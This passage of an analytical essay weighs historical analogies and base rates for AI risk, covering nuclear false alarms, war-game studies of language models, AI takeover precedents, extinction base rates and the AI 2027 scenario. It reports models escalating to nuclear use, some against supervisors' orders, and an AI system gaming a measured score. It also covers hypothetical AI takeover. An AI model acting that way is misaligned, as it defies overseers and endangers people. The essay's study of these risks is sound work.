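The two cases have different implications for automation. In 1979, officers discovered the error mainly by comparing sets of data, which software can do faster than people. Scharre accepts that automation could give leaders better information and more time. Petrov also had to judge whether a five-missile attack made sense. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that language models know what is at stake in a nuclear war and might reason much as Petrov did.

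The timing in 1979 supports Scharre's worry about speed. Officers took up to a minute to notice that anything was wrong, and six to eight minutes to be sure. A system that retaliated within seconds would have acted before anyone had doubts. The officers had those minutes because a missile from the Soviet Union takes about half an hour to arrive. Drones at close range or attacks on computer networks may leave far less time.

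But neither alarm had the feedback that defines a flash war. One side made a mistake, and the other did nothing in response. Feedback was possible, since Soviet officers might have seen American aircraft taking off and raised their own alert, which the Americans would then have seen. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction in 1980, a US official would only say he hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had complained to Carter about the November alarm, but the National Security Archive found it unclear whether his intelligence services had detected the alert or he had learned of it from the press. Scharre's scenario therefore takes its escalation mechanism from financial markets, and nuclear history mostly shows how one side's errors begin and end.

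A flash war would also need a further step to become a global catastrophe. It might end when the drones had destroyed each other. A nuclear war would follow only if leaders escalated or the automated systems reached nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* mentions a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Other barriers may be weaker than in 1983. Russian policy documents from 2020 and 2024 mention using nuclear weapons in response to reliable data on a missile launch, before any explosion, though Podvig thinks Russia's actual procedures have probably changed less than these documents suggest.

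### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what language models would do in a leader's place. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, copies of one model governed eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peaceful diplomacy to a full nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. Some simulations began calmly, while others began with an invasion or a cyberattack.

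According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), all five models escalated early in the simulations, in some cases suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date. The paper also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of twelve later models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. The problem also occurred in models with better reasoning.

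Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear leaders in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever surrendered or gave in completely. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which suggests that time pressure can affect a model's choices as well as a person's.

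These results are a good reason not to give such models authority over weapons, but a game differs from a real command system in important ways. The models had no radar to check and no chain of officers who could refuse an order. Nobody dies in a game, and a model may treat it as fiction or as a contest to win. The researchers also put nuclear attack on the list of options. Above all, Petrov had to decide whether an attack was happening, whereas players in these games usually know what their opponent has done.

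A test closer to the 1983 case would give models a mix of real and false warnings and count both kinds of error. A program that dismissed every warning would have been right about both historical alarms, but it would be useless in a real attack. Scharre calls the underlying problem the "always/never dilemma", because commanders want nuclear weapons to always work when a leader orders their use and to never go off otherwise.

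### When differences help and when likeness misleads

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many of their uses of it do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. Critics often reject the comparison because AI is software with uses throughout the economy and private companies lead its development. Some scholars, however, borrow concepts such as deterrence and then work out where AI departs from them. Others look for policies to avoid. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that locked in one country's lead might fail for the same reason.

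The differences between nuclear technology and AI can also be informative. Inspectors can measure nuclear material but can't easily monitor software, so some of the scholars Hatz reviewed propose controlling computer chips instead. Her review makes a good case that an imperfect analogue can be useful. It doesn't show that people who use one make better decisions, because Hatz examined how scholars used the comparison, not whether their conclusions proved right.

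Evidence about decisions is less encouraging. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked Stanford students how the United States should respond to an invented crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small democracy. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version, which evoked the Second World War, recommended more forceful intervention, though these details had no bearing on what the country should do. They did not rate the crisis as more like that war than the other students did, so they may not have noticed the influence.

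The results of an experiment with students might not apply to experienced officials, but Yuen Foong Khong found a similar problem at the top of the US government. In *Analogies at War* (1992), he studied the decisions that took the United States into a major war in Vietnam in 1965. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers often compared Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had saved the South but had drawn China into the war by advancing too far north. Khong argued that this comparison helps explain why they chose gradual bombing and ground troops over withdrawal or a much heavier attack. They used the comparison in private as well as in speeches, so it was probably more than a way to sell the policy.

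George Ball, a senior State Department official, told his colleagues that South Korea had had a stable government and the support of the United Nations, while South Vietnam had neither. They kept using the comparison anyway. Hatz's scholars have time to examine such differences and learn from them, but officials in a crisis may just use the case they know best.

Fujimoto and Benz openly put clarity above precision in their nuclear analogy, partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. But shared intuitions don't make an analogy sound, and Johnson's advisers also shared intuitions about Korea. The story of Petrov in 1983 is just as easy to remember, and it suggests keeping a person at the console as the remedy. If Podvig is right, the Soviet policy of waiting for explosions before launching was a more important protection, and a government that kept an officer on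 duty but dropped that policy would have lost the stronger safeguard.

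## From lists of precedents to base rates

President Johnson's advisers relied heavily on one familiar case. Writers on AI can reduce the danger of doing the same by using many cases at once. *Analysis of key AI analogies* notes that no precedent matches AI on all of the fifty or more features that matter for governing it, and that people who rely on a single comparison become overconfident.

A writer can list the cases or count them, but a list made up only of failures cannot supply a base rate.

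### Thirteen risks and their precedents

In January 2026 James Miller, the Smith College economist who had also compared AI with Cortés, published *Precedents for the Unprecedented*. People can easily dismiss warnings about superintelligence as fearmongering because it has never existed. Miller wanted to show that the feared dangers follow patterns that have already caused serious harm. He describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with cases from history, business and biology.

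One risk is that people will give powerful AI systems control of important institutions, as if they were hiring a loyal contractor. Miller compares this to rulers whose hired soldiers turned on them. The Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' household troops, murdered the emperor Pertinax in AD 193 and then auctioned the throne to Didius Julianus.

Another is that an AI system will maximise a measured score in ways that undermine what its designers wanted. For this, Miller cites the 2008 Chinese milk scandal. Buyers tested milk for nitrogen as a stand-in for protein, so suppliers watered the milk down and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. The milk passed the test, but infants who drank it suffered kidney damage and some died.

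Miller also goes back more than two billion years, to when bacteria began to release large amounts of oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life that existed then. He treats this as a precedent for Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, because the bacteria transformed the planet without any hostility to the organisms they killed.

The milk case is the most convincing of these because almost the same mechanism applies to AI. A dairy supplier or an AI system in training that is rewarded for passing a test may find it easier to fool the test than to provide what the test is meant to measure. The oxygen case is much weaker because the change took many millions of years, and nothing alive at the time could notice it or respond.

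Miller agreed with a reader that the essay would have been stronger if it had included successful defences. His own examples already contain some. In at least three of the ten cases in his section on hired power, the employer won. Carthage eventually defeated its rebellious mercenaries. In 1826, the Ottoman sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, an infantry corps that had killed and deposed earlier sultans. In 2023, Russia's Wagner Group called off its march on Moscow within a day, and its leader died in a plane crash two months later.

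Other hired forces never rebelled on this scale, so they do not appear in lists of precedents. Gurkha soldiers from Nepal, for example, have served Britain for more than two hundred years. After the milk scandal, officials in China and elsewhere began testing for melamine directly.

Such cases would have given readers some idea of what works. Mahmud moved against the Janissaries only after he had artillery units he could trust, which suggests that an employer needs some force that the hired force does not control. The milk inspectors recovered by measuring the harm directly instead of relying on the old proxy.

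A list of failures is enough for Miller's stated aim, since each one shows that such a failure is possible. But in his conclusion, Miller argues that people are taking on roles that history has shown to be fatally exposed. That argument depends on how often such arrangements end badly, which his cases can't show because he chose them for ending badly.

### How a trading company came to rule Bengal

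Miller's entry on the English East India Company is a good one to test, because we know what happened to many similar firms. He describes a company that began with narrow commercial goals and drifted into government as its power grew. He thinks AI systems introduced to manage logistics, trade or finance could take over in the same way, without a dramatic coup.

The East India Company received its charter in 1600. For a century and a half it mostly ran trading posts on the Indian coast, with the permission of the Mughal emperors or local rulers. In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured its settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook the settlement for the Company and then plotted against the nawab with Bengali bankers and Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders.

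The two sides met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. Clive had about 3,100 men, most of them Indian, against an army of roughly 50,000. But commanders who had joined the plot held back much of that army. The Company won and made Mir Jafar nawab.

In 1760 the East India Company replaced Mir Jafar, the nawab of Bengal, with Mir Qasim, who tried to govern independently and went to war with the Company. In October 1764 about 7,000 Company troops defeated some 40,000 men at Buxar, where Mir Qasim's allies included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. The following August the emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal.

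Taxes from that grant paid for a larger army, which conquered more land for the Company to tax. The British government began to supervise the Company in 1773 and took over its territories in 1858, by which time the Company ruled most of the subcontinent directly or through dependent princes. The takeover replaced one foreign ruler with another, and Indians did not regain their independence until 1947.

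Miller's account of the East India Company as a firm that drifted into government leaves out the sovereign powers it held by charter. *Outsourcing Empire* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) describes it as a "company-state", a profit-making firm with powers of war, peace and rule, so it was always more than a merchant. An AI system that schedules deliveries has no comparable authority, and the analogy fits better if a government has already let AI systems use force or collect revenue.

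### Companies that stayed merchants

English monarchs chartered many other trading companies. The Muscovy Company, chartered in 1555, traded with Russia. When the English executed their king in 1649, the tsar expelled English merchants from the Russian interior, and the company could do little about it. It went on trading until 1917 and survives as a charity.

The Levant Company traded in the Ottoman Empire from 1592 to 1825 and never governed a province. Neither did the Eastland Company, which traded around the Baltic, or the Barbary Company, which traded with Morocco.

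Companies with sovereign powers had mixed results. The Dutch East India Company built an empire in what is now Indonesia, so the English East India Company was not a unique accident. The Dutch West India Company and England's Royal African Company had similar institutions but never matched the two East India companies. According to Blumlo's *Review of Outsourcing Empire*, Phillips and Sharman attribute this to European rulers, who were close enough to the Atlantic to interfere, and to rival companies, which cut into profits. The Hudson's Bay Company prospered in northern Canada because it was remote and attracted little attention.

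Two of the nine companies built large empires in Asia, a rate of 22%. If only the five with sovereign powers count, the rate is 40%. It rises to 60% if the Hudson's Bay Company also counts as a ruler, since it had a legal claim to a vast territory with few inhabitants. A longer list would change the rate again, because later companies governed parts of Borneo and southern Africa. None of these percentages is a usable estimate of the chance that a commercial AI system will take over a state, but they are all lower than the 100% that a reader who knew only about Bengal would have estimated for companies.

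The companies that stayed merchants also help explain why the East India Company became a conqueror. The Ottoman and Russian governments were strong enough to set the terms of trade and expel foreigners who broke them, and for a long time the Mughals were too. In 1686 the East India Company went to war with the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb to get better terms, lost, and had to apologise and pay an indemnity. It conquered Bengal only after Aurangzeb died in 1707 and the empire broke up into rival states.

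Miller's example includes a successful defence against the East India Company. The Company had also become stronger by 1757, partly through fighting the French in southern India, so Mughal weakness was probably not the only cause of its later success. Still, the comparison suggests that governments should watch whether they could still remove a commercial AI system and manage without it, which they can check while the system is doing nothing wrong.

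### Six reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff set out to count precedents rather than just list them. He used past events to estimate the chance that superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence that exceeds human abilities) would cause human extinction by 2070. He also estimated the share of the resources now available to humans that it would come to control. He called the work rough and offered the results as priors, which are starting estimates that a forecaster should adjust in light of other evidence.

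He used six main reference classes and collected several estimates within most of them. He then averaged the estimates in two ways, both times giving more weight to those he found more credible. One was the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. The other was the geometric mean, for which he converted each probability into odds, multiplied the odds together and took the appropriate root. The geometric mean gives very small estimates much more influence.

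| Reference class | Extinction within 50 years: arithmetic mean (geometric mean) | Resources controlled after 50 years: arithmetic mean (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% (0.5%) | 6.0% (0.01%) |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% (0.0004%) | – |
| Past inventions | 3.9% (2.8%) | 13.7% (9.2%) |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% (29.4%) |
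| AI systems up to 2023 | 0.07% (0.14%) | 30.5% (55.8%) |
| Defective products | 2.3% (0.06%) | – |

Putting these together, Freitas-Groff concluded that the chance of extinction by 2070 could reasonably be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with an average between 0.03% and 4%. The two averages are the geometric mean (0.032%) and the arithmetic mean (3.75%) of the same estimates, so the choice of average alone changes the answer by a factor of more than 100.

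The figures for control of resources ranged from 5% to 60%, with an average between 16% and 26%. He was surprised that they were so much higher than the figures for extinction. They are higher because no invention has yet wiped out humanity, but several have transformed society, and both humans and their organisations have taken over a large share of the world's resources.

The second range combines shares with probabilities, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges, and readers could easily mistake it for the chance of an AI takeover. His measures for governments and corporations include US government spending as a share of the economy (43.7%) and the proportion of people who are citizens of some state (99.9%). Neither implies that anyone has lost control for good. His figures for AI come from projections of how much work machines could do, and people might still direct those machines. His figures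 for inventions are the chances that a major invention transforms the world.

The AI row also seems to contain an error. Freitas-Groff gives 34.3% as the lowest estimate of AI's share of the economy within fifty years, yet the weighted average is 30.5%, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest estimate in it. The error affects the resource figures but not the extinction figures.

Some classes fit the question badly. For defective products, he used records of recalled cars, withdrawn drugs and contaminated meat. Regulators eventually recall 58.5% of American car models for some fault, but only 8.2% for a fault that could kill. These figures are relevant to extinction risk only if almost any serious defect in a superhuman AI would be catastrophic, which some people believe.

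For existing AI systems, he fitted statistical curves to a small number of recorded deaths and extended them to eight billion deaths. The annual chance of everyone dying was effectively zero with a normal distribution (a bell curve), but as high as 1 in 10,000 with a Pareto distribution, which allows for rare and enormous events. None of the curves passed a test of fit to the data, and he warned readers to be very sceptical of the results.

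Freitas-Groff reasonably thinks that the class of other extinction threats gives too low a figure for AI. Asteroids and supernovas do not pursue goals, and an accident is unlikely to kill everyone, but people who fear AI mostly worry that a system might act deliberately.

### Half an imaginary extinction

The calculation for past inventions is the easiest to check. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of inventions and picked out those that an observer at the time might have feared would cause an extinction-like catastrophe. None of them did. Dividing the number of extinctions by the number of inventions gives a rate of zero, but hardly anyone would conclude that the next dangerous invention carries no risk.

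Statisticians deal with this by starting from a prior and updating it. Freitas-Groff used one called Beta(0.5, 0.5), which works as if he had already seen half an extinction and half a survival before looking at the record. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is

0.5/(*n* + 1)

His lowest figure corresponds to 81 inventions, which gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%.

The half in the numerator comes entirely from the prior. If he had started with one imaginary extinction and one imaginary survival, another common choice, the estimate would be 1/83, or 1.2%. With 0.05 of an extinction and 0.95 of a survival, it would be 0.05/82, or 0.06%. All three estimates are consistent with a record that contains no extinctions, so no historian could say which is right.

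The estimate depends just as much on how past inventions are counted. Inventions often replace earlier ones of the same kind, so Freitas-Groff also counted distinct categories instead of individual inventions. His result of 5% implies that he found nine categories. In a third version, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly consider an extinction threat and applied that share to past inventions. This gives about seven threatening inventions and an estimate of 6.3%, which is ten times his first estimate, although the history is the same.

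He also calculated how high the risk could be before humanity's survival became very surprising. As with the nuclear alarms, the chance of surviving *n* inventions is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *r* is the risk from each. That chance falls to 1% when *r* is about 5.5% for 81 inventions, or about 40% for nine. So the record rules out a high risk per invention only if we accept the longer list.

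Even that list may be less reassuring than it seems. Many of the 81 inventions may never have come close to killing everyone, so surviving them would be weak evidence that we would survive a technology that could, just as nuclear alarms that were easily dismissed were weak evidence about the later barriers. And, as with past collapses, nobody would be left to record an invention that had killed everyone. Freitas-Groff thinks this calculation should serve as an upper bound, since it ignores other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived. Someone who believes AGI is unlike any earlier invention would not accept the bound.

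### Mammoths, apes and mice

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species comparison, which many people already use informally. In *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, Bostrom pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, because humans have cleverer brains. Humanity's fate might come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way.

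Freitas-Groff quantified this by asking how many species died out after humans appeared. By one estimate he cites, half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths and giant ground sloths) disappeared soon after humans reached them. He then asked whether humans are typical of intelligent species. There are eight species of great ape, and he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average across great apes is an eighth of 50%, or 6.25%. Across all 450 or so primates, the average is 0.11%.

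These three figures show why the kind of average matters so much. Their arithmetic mean is 18.8%. Expressed as odds, they are 1 to 1, 1 to 15 and about 1 to 900, and the geometric mean is roughly 1 to 24, or 4%. The full class includes many more estimates, and the two means are 6.7% and 0.5%. (A later part of the same document gives 8.2% and 0.9%, so even these are approximate.)

Someone who gives humans, apes and primates each a one-third chance of being the right comparison should combine their figures with the arithmetic mean, because that is how probabilities combine when we are unsure which case we are in. Forecasters often use the geometric mean to combine several people's opinions about one question, but these three figures are answers to different questions. I would therefore put more trust in the higher figure, the arithmetic mean, if either.

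Neither average settles whether humans are the exception or the relevant case. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about power-seeking AI, noted that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, which suggests that greater intelligence does not usually bring control over other species. But the one species that did gain control is also the most intelligent, as Freitas-Groff recognises. If control comes only above some threshold of ability and AGI would be above it, then dividing by eight or 450 understates the danger.

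The base rate also depends on which animals we compare ourselves to. Megafauna suffered more than most animals, partly because they bred slowly, while rats have flourished alongside people. Another of Freitas-Groff's estimates is that 15.9% of mammal species will be extinct within a century, well below the share for megafauna. Humans breed slowly too, but there are billions of us, spread across every continent, and we can recognise a threat and organise against it.

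Extinct human relatives such as the Neanderthals might be a better comparison, since they needed much the same food and territory as our species. Freitas-Groff considered them but left them out because their history is too uncertain. He roughly guessed that our species may have wiped out one of about 18 such relatives, a rate close to his arithmetic mean for species in general. Changes in climate may have killed off many of the rest.

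The forecast also covers only fifty years, whereas humans took thousands to eliminate the megafauna. An AGI that changed the world at the pace of a biological species would cause almost no extinctions in fifty years, but one whose pace depended on the number of computations it performed could do everything that humans did. Freitas-Groff gave these two possibilities equal weight and counted the risk at a biological pace as zero. All the human-based risk in his fifty-year figures therefore comes from the assumption that an AGI's pace would depend on computation, and there is no historical evidence for that assumption.

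Between 62% and 80% of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for much longer. Freitas-Groff sees the sudden arrivals as a rough analogue for a sudden leap in AI capabilities. The difference in extinction rates fits the idea that gradual exposure gives the weaker side time to adapt, although the changing climate may also account for some of it.

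### The dispute over the outside view

People who start from base rates often appeal to research on planning. In a 1993 essay, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished forecasts based on the details of the case at hand (the inside view) from forecasts based on how similar cases turned out (the outside view). They wrote that if people apply both with equal skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate".

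Kahneman had learned this from experience. He was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel that expected to finish in about two years. He then asked a colleague, who had just given an optimistic estimate, how long similar teams had taken. The colleague realised that about 40% of them had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

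Freitas-Groff argues that when we can't check our results, it is sensible to start with a method that has worked where we could. He adds that theories about AI often make claims about intelligence in general. For example, Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that any intelligent agent tends to seek resources. If so, intelligent animals should too, and their history provides some test of the thesis.

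The second argument is stronger than the first. A curriculum team obviously belongs with other curriculum teams, and the colleague could remember enough of them to give a range. Nobody can assign superhuman AGI to a reference class so easily, so the outside view's success in planning is weak evidence of how well it works for AGI.

Yudkowsky objected to people who say they are taking the outside view and treat that as settling the discussion. Because base rates often feel wrong even when they are right, such people can dismiss any argument that the present case is different. Freitas-Groff agrees that this is a misuse and says reference classes should start the conversation.

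*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies to the economist Robin Hanson, who uses long-run economic trends to forecast the effects of AI. It parodies convenient trends by inventing a 200-million-year cycle of extinctions, at the end of which burrowing rodents are due to inherit the surface. It argues that we should reason about causes first. For example, past growth rates help predict how a 100-megaton bomb will affect the economy only if we already have reason to think the economy will survive the blast.

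That rule would exclude silly trends, but it would not have helped Kahneman's team. They understood their own project in detail and still got the date badly wrong because they did not foresee the many ordinary delays. A writer with a detailed causal story about AI could make the same mistake. It is safer to use both a causal story and a base rate, and to investigate when they disagree.

Critics of the outside view also complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that favours its own conclusion. A sceptic proposes past inventions, a worried opponent answers with the extinction of the mammoths, and neither persuades the other. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of results still shows which estimates are reasonable. In his collection, only the effect of humans on megafauna gives a chance of extinction above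 about 50%, so he thinks the other classes provide some reason to doubt such high figures. They also provide reason to doubt that the risk is negligible.

His reply is only partly convincing, because the spread depends on which classes he happened to think of and how much he trusted them. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is also too wide to guide many decisions. His other reply, that the exercise shows which comparison each side needs, is better. Someone who puts the risk at 60% has to explain why humanity would be in a position like the mammoths', and someone who puts it at 1 in a million has to explain why a system that pursues goals would be no more dangerous than an asteroid. Both explanations require an account of causes, which counting cases does not provide. Freitas-Groff ended up with higher probabilities than his reference classes gave.

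## AI 2027: trends and war games in place of historical cases

Kokotajlo used the conquistadors to argue that an AI takeover was possible. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a later scenario of how one might unfold, relied instead on recent trends in AI, war games, and comments from more than 100 people. It compared writing such a scenario to predicting the course of a third world war, except that superhuman AI would be "an even larger departure from past case studies".

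### One beginning and two endings

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. In mid-2025 its clumsy AI assistants attract few users, but coding agents begin to change programmers' work. By early 2026 OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50% faster with AI help than it could without it. In mid-2026 China's leader starts to nationalise Chinese AI research, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model.

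Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a critical review, summarises the scenario's later months. By June 2027 human researchers no longer contribute anything, and by September AI research is moving 50 times faster than in 2025. A whistleblower goes to the New York Times. A committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to continue with a system that may be misaligned, knowing that China is close behind.

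In the first ending the committee continues, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the second it slows down and spends more on safety. People survive, most of them on a basic income, while a small group of executives and officials holds most of the power. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that this could fairly be called technofeudalism. He put the earliest AI attack on humans at 2030, once machines could run enough of the economy to survive without people.

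### How the writers built it

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the period they thought would follow from it, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They had no particular ending in mind, and added a second ending to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends straight lines on graphs of computing power, algorithmic improvement and test scores, and it describes this part as much better grounded than the rest. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, so the earlier trends no longer apply. AI 2027 says the change from an AI that is a good research engineer to one that is superhuman at everything could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower than it describes.

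Like a historical case, a trend is a record of the past and may not apply to the future. Extrapolating it assumes that whatever caused the trend will continue. Trends have the advantage of being about AI itself, and new data arrive every few months, but they include no data on an AI takeover because none has happened yet.

The writers didn't think their own story was likely in every detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author and successful competitive forecaster, accepted that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true, as the conjunction rule implies, but thought specific claims were worth working through even when each is improbable. Kokotajlo's median date for the explosive phase had also moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, though he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year.

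### What a concrete story exposes

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in October 2025, recommends the same method for testing policies. Anyone proposing a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and if they can't, something is wrong with the proposal.

One of the group's examples is retraining. In the past, workers displaced by machines found new kinds of jobs, so it seems natural for governments to respond to AI by teaching people new skills. Someone who writes this out as a story, starting from AI that can do all office work, has to say where the office workers go. If they move into manual trades, the writer has to say whether there are enough such jobs, and how long automated researchers would need to build robots that can do that work too.

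The example is a good one, and the story shows exactly where the analogy no longer holds, so someone who still favours retraining knows which assumption to dispute. It doesn't prove that retraining would fail, because that conclusion mostly follows from the writer's initial assumption that AI could do nearly everything.

The method also shows when people have ignored incentives. For example, a proposal for an international treaty may assume that countries will comply, when by default they would race and look for ways out. The group therefore asks whether each actor in the story has already done everything that serves its interests. A reader objected that this makes little sense for leaders who act out of ego or on a whim. The group had partly anticipated this objection. It accepts that people may act against their interests but wants the writer to explain why.

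Contradictions are also easier to notice in a story. While drafting a later scenario, the group wanted to have the United States and China agree on a pause before AI could replace programmers. It then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so it went back and added a crash programme to develop it.

Kokotajlo's group acknowledges that scenarios have several drawbacks. They take longer to read than lists of principles. Readers can't tell which details matter or how confident the writer is in each, so debates get stuck on trivia. Writers can also develop what the group calls illusory confidence, becoming more confident merely because they have been concrete, while staying confused about the parts they glossed over. The group thinks the biggest danger may be anchoring, where planners prepare for the one future they have described in detail, and it recommends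 checking each policy against several other futures.

A scenario could also influence the events it describes. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies, mostly welcomed the attempt to frighten people into action (in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*). But Saffron Huang, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Inference Magazine, feared that making a terrible outcome seem unavoidable would make it more likely.

### What players can show

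Some of the material for *AI 2027* came from about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each participant plays a company, a government or another actor and decides what it would do as events develop. A lone writer has to imagine every side's moves and tends to give opponents convenient ones, which a player trying to win for China has no reason to choose. Kokotajlo's group values the games because the resulting stories already reflect what each side wants.

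In Intelligence Rising, a separate game with a longer record, players represent governments and AI companies, and facilitators work out the consequences of their choices. The facilitators, including Shahar Avin and Ross Gruetzemacher, reported in 2024 on 43 games over four years. They found that races between players were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe usually depended on cooperation between rivals.

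Such results don't provide a base rate, because the games aren't independent trials of the world. If 20 of 25 games ended in a race, it wouldn't follow that a real race has an 80% chance. Organisers decide how fast AI improves, what a lead is worth and whether anyone can verify a treaty. If the rules make a six-month lead decisive, sensible players will race in nearly every game, and their agreement will mainly reflect the rules. Players from the same professional circles may also share ideas about what a Chinese official or a chief executive would do. And, as in the crisis games with language models, nobody suffers if a move goes badly.

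Organisers could test how much of the agreement comes from shared assumptions by running the same game with a smaller advantage for the leader, or by recruiting retired diplomats and officials who have never thought about superintelligence. If those players raced too, the result would be more informative. Until then, the games are good evidence that a move is possible and that someone with those incentives might choose it, but poor evidence of how often anyone would.

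### A curve that reaches infinity

The scenario came with a statistical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a leading company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code.

The model drew on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system can complete at a given success rate. In the version titotal examined, the horizon at an 80% success rate started at 15 minutes and first doubled after 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to an ordinary exponential curve, where each doubling takes equally long, and about 40% to a "superexponential" one, where each takes 10% less time than the one before.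 On the second curve, *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>)/0.1 months

However large *n* is, this never exceeds 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting point.

This makes the forecast strangely insensitive to how good AI is today. Growing from 15 minutes to a month of work (167 hours) takes about 9.4 doublings, or 28 months on this curve. Starting at 15 seconds instead would require about 15.3 doublings but take only 36 months, so a sixtyfold difference in starting ability changes the date by eight months. On an ordinary exponential curve with the same first doubling time, the same difference would change it by more than two years.

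titotal found the arguments for this particular curve thin. The model also added a speed-up from AI's help with research to every curve, including the supposedly ordinary one. Run backwards, it implied that research had been far slower in 2022 than one of the forecasters himself believed. A second, preferred method appeared to rest on fitting a curve to test scores, but the simulation did not use the result, because the forecasters had entered the date by hand. And a graph that the team had shared widely did not come from the model at all.

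With only 11 data points, many other curves fit. titotal drew six, each with a story to justify it. On these curves, superhuman coding arrives anywhere from within a year to about ten years away, or never.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal for finding the errors, paid a $500 reward and promised corrections. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that their model was still the best available, so critics should try to build a better one. That is a fair challenge to someone who needs a date, but a weak model isn't reliable just because there is no better one. A planner can also choose policies that work across a wide range of dates, as titotal recommended.

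AI Futures Project then revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December to replace the original, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group also estimated the date from programmers' productivity and from company revenue, and got similar answers.

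In November 2026 METR reported on 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. They now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

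Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. titotal had warned that the model's wide ranges still understated the uncertainty. This surprise supports that warning, although progress was faster than the model predicted rather than slower.

The new estimate is uncertain too. If 80% of a doubling is attributed to AI on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is a factor of 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.7. At the bottom of METR's range, the factor is 1.3<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.2, which would put Anthropic behind the scenario. In the scenario, algorithms account for about half of all progress and were already improving 50% faster by early 2026.

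### Too smooth

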